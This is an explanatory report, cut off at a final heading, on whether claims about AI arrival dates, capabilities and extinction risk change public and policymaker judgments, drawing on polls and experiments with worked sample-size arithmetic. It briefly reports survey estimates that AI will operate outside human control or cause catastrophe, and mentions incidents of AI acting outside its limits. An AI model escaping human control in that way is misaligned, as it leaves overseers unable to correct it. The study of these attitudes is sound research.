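# Which Claims About AI Progress Change Public and Policymaker Judgments of Risk

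## Kinds of claims about AI progress and how a change of judgment is measured

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about how capable AI systems are, how capable they will become, and how quickly. Company executives, researchers, campaigners and politicians make such claims in testimony, essays, papers and advertisements, often hoping to change what the public or lawmakers think about the technology's risks. The evidence on whether they succeed is uneven. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The overwhelming majority of the studies surveyed US adults as a whole rather than smaller groups such as policymakers. Much of the research also records attitudes without testing what changes them.

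### The claims

A speed claim is a statement about how soon a given level of AI will arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024): "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days." Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Other speed claims give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different levels of AI.

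An abruptness claim is a statement that the change will be sudden, for example because AI systems improve themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This claim is separate from a claim about when the change will happen. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his argument for the explosion. Similarly, a person can expect AGI by 2030 and still think its effects will take decades to work through.

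A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, either forecast or already demonstrated. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the model "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (standard tests such as a simulated bar exam), but that it was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Outsiders can check a demonstrated capability, but they cannot check a predicted date that has not yet arrived. Sometimes the demonstration is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits.

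Real statements often mix these kinds of claims. A prediction that AI will help amateurs make a biological weapon within three years is both a capability claim and a speed claim, and if listeners become alarmed, it is not obvious which part alarmed them.

Claims about AI progress can be compared with two other kinds of message, extinction warnings and reports of present harm. An extinction warning states that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The best known was published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and signed by hundreds of researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories named an outcome but did not specify when it might come, how suddenly, or through what ability. Reports of present harm, such as jobs lost to automation or discrimination by automated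 decision systems, involve no prediction. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 raises concern no more than a story about layoffs does, the forecast has added little. There is some reason to expect reports of ordinary harms to raise about as much concern as forecasts do. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

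### What can move

A judgment about risk has several parts, and a claim may change one without changing the others. Concern is how worried a person says they are. Estimated likelihood is the figure or phrase a person gives when asked how probable the harm is. Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person or legislature cares about. The last two parts are support for a particular policy and action, such as voting, writing to a representative or giving money. Researchers know much more about the first parts of this list than the last. Of the survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% concerned knowledge and beliefs, 4% feelings and 7% behaviour.

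In American polls from 2026, far more people thought AI was developing too fast than named it as a leading issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults held that view. In an October poll by the same organisations, 35% of respondents said AI was among the most important issues to their vote, against 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Respondents could name several issues, which raises the figure for each. Gallup (2026) instead asks an open question about the country's most important problem. In July 2026, fewer than one adult in 200 gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. After the November midterm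 elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The share of people who treated AI as important thus ranged from about a third to almost none, depending on the question.

Yet in those same elections, opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. A ballot measure presents the issue on its own, so voters can oppose data centres without ranking it above inflation. These votes shouldn't all be counted as judgments about AI risk, because some voters were probably thinking about electricity bills or land, and the measures probably reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organised.

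People who worry about AI may still not support more regulation, for several reasons. Some may think existing rules are enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes that included views on European Union rules, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought existing regulation went far enough. Others may have no party to vote for. In a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 51% of US adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults and found that the benefit people expected from AI predicted their support for using it but not their support for governing it. These findings are all correlational, so they suggest where persuasion might fail but don't prove that it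 does.

For a lawmaker, the steps are a public statement, a signature, a bill and a law, and each takes more effort or commitment than the one before. Expressing alarm at a hearing commits a senator to nothing. Signing an open letter or a campaign's pledge puts the senator's name to a text someone else wrote. A bill needs drafting and a sponsor, but members of the US Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year term and only a few hundred become law, so a new bill is weak evidence that the legislature as a whole has changed its view. A law needs committee time, majorities and an executive who does not veto it.

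Salience matters here too, though indirectly, because lawmakers decide how to spend their time partly by what they think voters care about. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to midterm voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A claim could persuade a member of Congress that AI is dangerous and still not lead to a bill if the member's staff don't expect voters to notice.

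### What each method can show

A survey experiment is a survey in which randomly chosen groups see different information before answering the same questions. Suppose that 1,000 people read a forecast of AGI by 2030 and another 1,000 read a text of the same length on some unrelated subject. Chance decides who reads what, so the groups should be alike on average in age, party, prior fear and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The effect of the forecast is then a subtraction:

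effect = average answer in the group that read the forecast − average answer in the group that did not

Random assignment is needed to separate the effect of a claim from the effects of who makes it and when. Outside an experiment, a Nobel laureate might make a claim a week after a frightening news story, to listeners who chose to come. If concern then rises, the laureate, the news and the listeners' own inclinations are all possible causes. In an experiment, both groups answer in the same week under the same headlines, and the researcher can attach the same name to every text, or no name. But if one group reads a famous scientist's forecast and the other reads nothing, the difference between them reflects both the forecast and the scientist. To separate the two, the researcher has to randomise the messenger as well.

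Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and randomly varied the features of each. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points, roughly four times the gap between government and company control or between international and national rules. Because the features were randomised, this difference can be read as causal. People who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety, but their views of the risk were not randomised, so the study can't establish whether making someone more worried would change the policy they prefer.

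Survey experiments have their own weaknesses. Participants read a text they might otherwise have skipped, hear no rebuttal, and usually answer within minutes, so a measured effect may fade by the following week. Lawmakers are also hard to recruit, because Congress has only 535 voting members and their staff limit access to them.

Campaigns that want to choose between messages often use MaxDiff, a test in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Analysts turn the picks into a ranking. The forced choice stops respondents from rating everything highly, as they could if they scored each message. But the ranking is relative to the set, so the top message may still be weak. People can also find a message compelling because they already believed it. In a dial test, members of a focus group rate a script moment by moment as they hear it. Campaigners can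 find the exact phrase at which ratings fall, which a questionnaire would not reveal. However, the groups are small, and a rising rating shows that listeners liked a passage, not that it changed their minds.

A repeated poll asks fresh samples the same question at intervals. It measures the direction and size of a trend well but is poor at identifying the cause. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Respondents heard many claims about AI during the year of rising pessimism, and many used AI products themselves, so the polls cannot show that any one claim caused the rise. The small change between March and September is also hard to interpret. Warnings about rogue AI agents came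 before the September poll, but the question was about daily life, so a person newly alarmed about rogue agents could have given the same answer as before.

Case histories compare what people said or did before and after an event, and they are often the only evidence available on lawmakers. Their strength is the written record, where a senator may cite an incident by name in a speech or a phrase from a briefing may turn up in a bill. But they have no comparison group of lawmakers who never heard the claim, so it is hard to tell what lawmakers would have done without it.

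Comparing surveys from before and after an event also doesn't establish what changed people's judgments, however precise the numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) rose from 50% to 70% over a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The arguments may well have caused the rise, but so might the speaker's manner, the company of others who had come to hear about the subject, or a wish to give the expected answer the second time. Estimates moved less among people who already knew the topic, which favours the arguments as the cause.

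### The ceiling effect

A claim can also fail to measurably change opinion because most people already hold the view being tested, a limit called the ceiling effect. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A message could raise support by at most 14 points. The realistic gain is smaller, because 9% were opposed and only about 5% had no settled view.

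An experiment could easily miss a gain of that size. With 600 people in each of two groups and support near 86%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 600) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 points. A message that won over every undecided person would only just clear it, and a message that won over half of them would look like a failure. A null result on a question like this is therefore poor evidence that the message does not work.

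The change to look for is in salience or intensity, both of which have a good deal of room to rise. In October, 35% of adults named AI among their most important voting issues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. Intensity does change over time. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

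More demanding questions also lower initial support, which leaves more room for it to rise. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, far fewer than the 86% who backed standards. The size of the drop depends on what a question asks people to accept. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), support was 89% for publishing safety-test results and only nine points lower for letting the federal government block a risky system. Making respondents choose between policies may not lower support much either, if one policy is very popular. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that voters picked mandatory safety standards over every alternative on offer.

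Any case should be described by who made which claim, to whom, and what changed. At the Harvard event, a speaker warned of extinction to an audience that had chosen to attend a book talk, and the audience's median estimate of likelihood rose by 20 points. That rise does not show whether anyone in the room went on to vote differently or write to Congress.

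## Arrival dates: experiments and surveys on how soon advanced AI will come

Claims about speed are the easiest to test in an experiment, because a researcher can change the year in a text and leave every other word alone. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, *The Journal of Politics*, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment on whether Americans who read that AI would soon take many jobs would worry more about automation or give more support to policies meant to soften its effects. Nearer dates mostly had neither effect.

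### An experiment with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read about job losses caused by "transformative AI", a loose term for AI that changes the economy on a very large scale. Their texts gave its arrival date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university account of the study, each text described experts predicting that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group received no timeline.

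Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about losing their job and gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not), limits on automation, and public money for retraining.

The texts given to the three dated groups differed only in the year, so comparing these groups with one another isolates the effect of the speed claim. Comparing all three with the control group measures the effect of what their texts shared, including the experts, the list of threatened professions and the presence of a date. The combined groups were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. A shorter timeline generally did not raise concern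 about job loss or support for any of the three policies. Telling people that AI could do these jobs therefore seems to have worried them a little, and adding that it would happen soon seems to have made almost no difference.

According to UC Merced's account, shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs, but only the 2060 text raised that worry significantly. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Menon and Zhang's abstract reports no general increase in worry from shorter dates, which fits the statement about 2060 better. People who read the texts also predicted that automation would come slightly sooner.

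### What a study of this size could detect

These results mean little without knowing how large an effect the study would have caught. If the four groups were equal, each had 2,440 / 4 = 610 people. The usual yardstick is the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of finding statistically significant. For two groups of 610, and a yes-or-no question on which opinion splits evenly, it is

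2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 610) ≈ 0.080

or 8 percentage points. The square root is the standard error, roughly the size of the gap that chance alone produces between two groups that don't really differ. The 2.8 is the 1.96 of a 95% margin of error plus 0.84, the extra needed for a true effect to clear that margin four times out of five. For a rating, such as worry about job loss, the equivalent is 0.16 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

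If reading "2026" instead of "2060" raised the share of worried people by 4 points, that would be a substantial effect for one short text, equal to more than ten million people across the adult population. But a study with groups of 610, the size Menon and Zhang used, would find a significant difference only about 29% of the time. Reliably detecting a true effect of 3 points would take about 4,400 people per group, seven times as many.

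Combining the three dated groups gives 1,830 people to compare with 610, which lowers the smallest detectable difference somewhat, to about 6.5 points. This may partly explain why the combined comparison showed an effect on concern when most of the single-date comparisons did not.

The 2060 result also needs care because a gap between one dated group and the control group has to reach about 5.6 points to be significant. If the 2060 text raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 text by 5, only the 2060 effect would be significant, although the two effects would be nearly the same. Three dates and four main outcomes (worry and the three policies) also give twelve comparisons with the control group. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The real chance is lower because the comparisons are not independent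 (someone who favours retraining probably also favours a basic income), but it is still well above 5%.

Menon and Zhang conclude that people who hear that human-level AI could arrive within a few years "don't dramatically revise their expectations or demand new policies". Their data support this, because a dramatic change would have been larger than 8 points. They also describe the public's expectations as "remarkably stable", but a single survey is weaker evidence for that, and they acknowledge that theirs could not follow the same people over time.

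### Why a nearer date might not cause more worry

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. On that theory, a near date should make job loss feel more real. There are several possible reasons why it didn't.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though they did not test how credible people found each forecast. Expert opinion at the time gives the idea some support. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people). Of the three dates, 2060 was the closest to this estimate,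 at 13 years away, compared with 17 for 2030 and 21 for 2026, although few respondents would have known this.

The record of such forecasts also gives people some reason to discount them. The researchers' median had been 2060 in a similar survey in 2022, so it moved 13 years in about one year. Forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever asked, although the data are limited. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical question with a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, Live Science reported that month. The fact that past predictions came too early may no longer be a good reason to dismiss near dates.

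Another possibility is that the near dates told people nothing new. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) presents the AIMS survey, a repeated, nationally representative survey of US adults. In 2023 it asked respondents to guess how many years from now various kinds of AI would arrive, and the median answer for AGI was two years. Someone who already expected AGI by 2025 would learn little from a text that said 2026. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

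But if most people already expected advanced AI within a few years, the 2060 text should have reassured them by postponing it more than three decades. Instead, worry about job loss rose in the 2060 group. Perhaps people expect AGI soon but expect to lose their own jobs much later, in which case a 2026 date for job losses would still be news to them.

It is also unclear whether the public expects AGI soon. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed it. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and the expected wait was more than 20 years. By contrast, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, with an expected wait of six to ten years.

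The wording of the questions probably matters more than the difference between Sweden and the United States. The AIMS question assumed that AGI would arrive and asked for an estimate in years. The Swedish survey first let respondents say that AI would not lead to such machines, and only those who said it would went on to choose a period. Its description was also more demanding, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human, which suggests that many people have no worked-out timeline. The two beliefs are consistent if superintelligence need not include manual skill, but few respondents are likely to have reasoned that way. If people make up a date when asked, a text that gives them a new one does not have to displace a firm belief, but they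 may forget the new date just as easily.

An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced concern, but it raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on their prior beliefs. Something similar could have happened with the dates. If a near date raised support for a basic income by 6 points among people who already feared automation, and lowered it by 6 points among an equal number who thought the forecast was hype, the average effect would be zero. Testing for this by splitting each group of 610 in half would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 11 points, so the study was too small to show whether this happened.

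People may also not see a forecast about software engineers, clerks and teachers as applying to them. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Worry about one's own job therefore has room to grow, so a ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation. Difficulty grasping exponential growth may also keep people from seeing a forecast as relevant to them, since a person who sees a chatbot make mistakes today may not picture how different it could be in two years.

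None of this explains why increased concern, where it occurred, did not carry over to policy views. Zhang had found the same gap in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Raising people's awareness of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers or reduce their opposition to globalisation. Participants kept their anti-immigration and anti-trade views even after they saw evidence that automation was by far the larger risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). That work, which Zhang published in 2022, did not depend on how near the threat was. Opinions on a basic income probably rest on older views about government and work, which one text about AI does not change.

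The most important limit of Menon and Zhang's study for judgments of AI risk is that it was about job loss. Early dates bear on danger for a different reason, because they leave less time to develop safeguards. A person could be calm about their job in 2030 and still be alarmed that nobody would know how to control a superintelligent system by then. Menon and Zhang's texts were about replacing workers, and their three main policies were about workers and automation, not the companies that build AI. A closer test would vary the dates in a text about losing control of AI. It could then ask questions like those Lundgren and Tallberg asked before showing people their regulatory proposals. Their respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, how predictable its consequences were, and whether it required regulation.

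Newer experiments address other parts of the problem. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. They examined what people knew about AI and automation and what economic effects they expected. If split into four equal groups, a sample of that size could reveal differences as small as about 3.7 points, compared with 8 points in Menon and Zhang's case. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, addresses the problem of people exempting themselves. Its experiment corrects people's beliefs about the automation risk in their own job, then measures their economic anxiety and support for policies.

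Sample size remains a problem. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that received ethics approval from Cornell University in June 2026, plans to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. The smallest difference it could detect between two such groups is about 12.5 points, so if it finds no effect, that will be weaker evidence of absence than Menon and Zhang's. Campaigners who put a date for job losses in an advertisement therefore have no good reason to expect a large gain from the date itself, but the experiments don't exclude a small one.

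### Forecasts by national security practitioners

The closest evidence on officials is a survey that did not vary the arrival date. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 17% in Congress, as members, staff or employees of a support agency. The answers are therefore mostly evidence about the executive branch, and only a little about lawmakers.

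IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and took participants' suggestions of other people to invite. About 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent people who regard AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also has a stake in the subject. The timing may also have affected the answers. The survey opened just after the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI model, and closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became public, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

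Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that "AGI-like" systems would exist, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032. Of the respondents, 63% expected such systems by that year and 80% by 2035. The median for the transition to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought it would never happen. Seventeen people gave their three years in an impossible order, and two more had reversed them. For the seventeen, the analysts kept the middle year and discarded the 10% and 90% years, so the best guesses are more reliable than the ranges around them.

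The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% chose a probability of 10% or more, while most chose lower figures. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Most respondents evidently did not think that losing control would usually lead to mass death, or they had different events in mind when they answered the two questions. The second explanation is quite possible, since "outside human control" could cover anything from a rogue software agent to a takeover.

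IST's leaders have sometimes overstated these results. At the launch event, Mariami Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33%, which is closer to doubt than to confidence. The survey's foreword states that a majority already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is 31% of the full sample. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24% were too uncertain to name a threshold.

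Like the public in the Quinnipiac poll, these respondents were more concerned about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself. When they ranked the threats that AI posed to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% put automated disinformation there. For humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the figure was 39%, the same as for security flaws in AI systems.

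### Restraint or racing

The belief that AGI will arrive by 2032 can lead people to support opposite policies. One person may conclude that the United States must build it first, because a rival with AGI would be worse than an imperfect American system. Another may conclude that six years is too short to learn how to control such a system, and that governments should slow its development. The Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy argues for racing on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

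When IST asked respondents to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward or strongly prioritised safety, and 29% leaned toward or strongly prioritised speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but if all 111 people answered, the safety group was larger by about three people. Strong views were less evenly split, with 12% strongly prioritising safety and 2% strongly prioritising speed.

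The totals don't show whether the people with the earliest dates were the cautious ones, but they limit how many could have been. Overall, 80% expected AGI by 2035, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. If the same people answered both questions, between 15% and 40% (32 / 80) of those expecting AGI by 2035 could have leaned toward safety, and between 11% and 36% (29 / 80) toward speed. Neither camp can be a majority of that group, but the totals don't show which is larger.

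When asked which type of AI development should take priority, only 10% of respondents picked general-purpose systems with high autonomy, the type closest to AGI. Even if all of them expected AGI by 2035, they would make up only one in eight of the respondents who did. Among these practitioners, then, expecting AGI soon rarely went with wanting to prioritize it. More of them, 28%, preferred narrow systems with high autonomy, so some may still want to race in military or cyber applications. Most respondents (61%) also wanted the US to pursue arms control agreements for weapons that use AI.

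In written comments, several respondents reported that their forecasts had shortened in recent months and that control felt less assured than before, which suggests that concern can rise as forecasts shorten. Others thought the date was irrelevant. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and another argued that the military could improve its capabilities without judging whether AGI was likely. A claim about speed is unlikely to change the policy views of people who reason this way.

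The American public, by contrast, leans toward restraint, and many Americans also expect large changes soon. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in February 2026 that 70% of 1,741 registered voters thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Asked directly about the trade-off, voters consistently chose rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. But these two views may have a common source, rather than one causing the other. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that Swedes tended to hold several expectations about AI together. Most people in the group they call ambivalent (42% of the sample) expected uncontrollable superintelligence, mass unemployment and damage to democracy, while few in the optimistic group (47%) expected any of these. Someone's forecast for advanced AI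 may thus partly reflect a general outlook, and hearing a new date would not necessarily change that outlook or the policies that go with it.

To learn in which direction a nearer date shifts their views, researchers would have to randomise the date officials are given, as Menon and Zhang did with the public. Recruiting enough officials would be difficult. If IST had split its 111 respondents into two groups and given each a different arrival year, it could have detected only differences of about 27 percentage points or more in their policy views.

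## Extinction warnings in headlines, articles and a public talk

Changing the arrival date in a text about job losses barely affected Americans' opinions. Extinction warnings tend to raise people's estimates of the danger, even though they often give no date. Researchers have tested warnings ranging from one sentence to an hour of talk and discussion, and the longer ones did not always have a larger effect.

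### One sentence and five headlines

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning about AI in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 US adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One group read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Another read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, a third read both statements, and a control group read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. On an index from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it), people who had read the warning averaged 2.41 and the control group 2.50, a difference that was not statistically significant.

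It was also too small for the study to detect reliably. The gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with roughly 480 people in each group the smallest detectable effect was

2.8 × √(2 / 480) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

or nearly twice as much. Pictures seem to have helped a little. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning beside images of menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, although the pictures had no effect by themselves. The index also measured support for AI, so readers could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers to any of the three questions.

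Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked about the danger itself. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans for all three. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

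Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

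Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that stayed significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered. A dash means they report no result.

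| Judgment | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
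| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not changing their answers. That is a real but modest effect for five headlines. The effect also depends on the answer scale. In June it covered about 6% of the five-point scale but only about 3% of the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after the correction.

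Hoes and Gilardi noticed another weakness in the capability question after February. Respondents rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, so someone could give a higher answer because catastrophe now seemed possible, without thinking it any more probable. Hoes and Gilardi therefore added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

In June, every group rated present harms higher than catastrophe, both on what AI could do and on what they expected within ten years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks". The difference comes from people finding present harms more probable, since they rated the impact of the two kinds of outcome about equally. Human extinction would plainly be a larger event than biased hiring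 software, but a ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much larger.

### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a complaint that became common in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Nature* made it in an editorial that year, which said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess unlikely disasters, quotes this passage in order to answer it. The complaint assumes that attention is limited, so people who start to worry about extinction will worry less about deepfakes or discrimination. If so, people who read the extinction headlines should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

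Extinction headlines mostly did not lead readers to take AI's present harms less seriously. In February, readers of these headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because the headlines made them warier of AI in general. They also rated those harms as more likely, though not significantly so after correction. The only contrary result came in May, when extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so dismissing this result would be a mistake.

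The larger June experiment did not repeat the distraction effect found in May. It estimated a rise of 0.11, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in June everyone rated all of them. Either difference might have mattered. Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than this evidence supports, but their text fairly reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

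The experiments test only whether extinction warnings distract individuals from today's harms, but the complaint is often about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype draws effort away from today's harms. Each step could fail, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not mean less attention to harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, agendas and regulators' attention.

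The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether extinction warnings drew attention and funding away from AI's existing harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October, five months after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory software, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. By contrast, at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes could better deal with other risks. There is no way to know what any of these bodies would have done without the extinction warnings.

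### Arguments and articles

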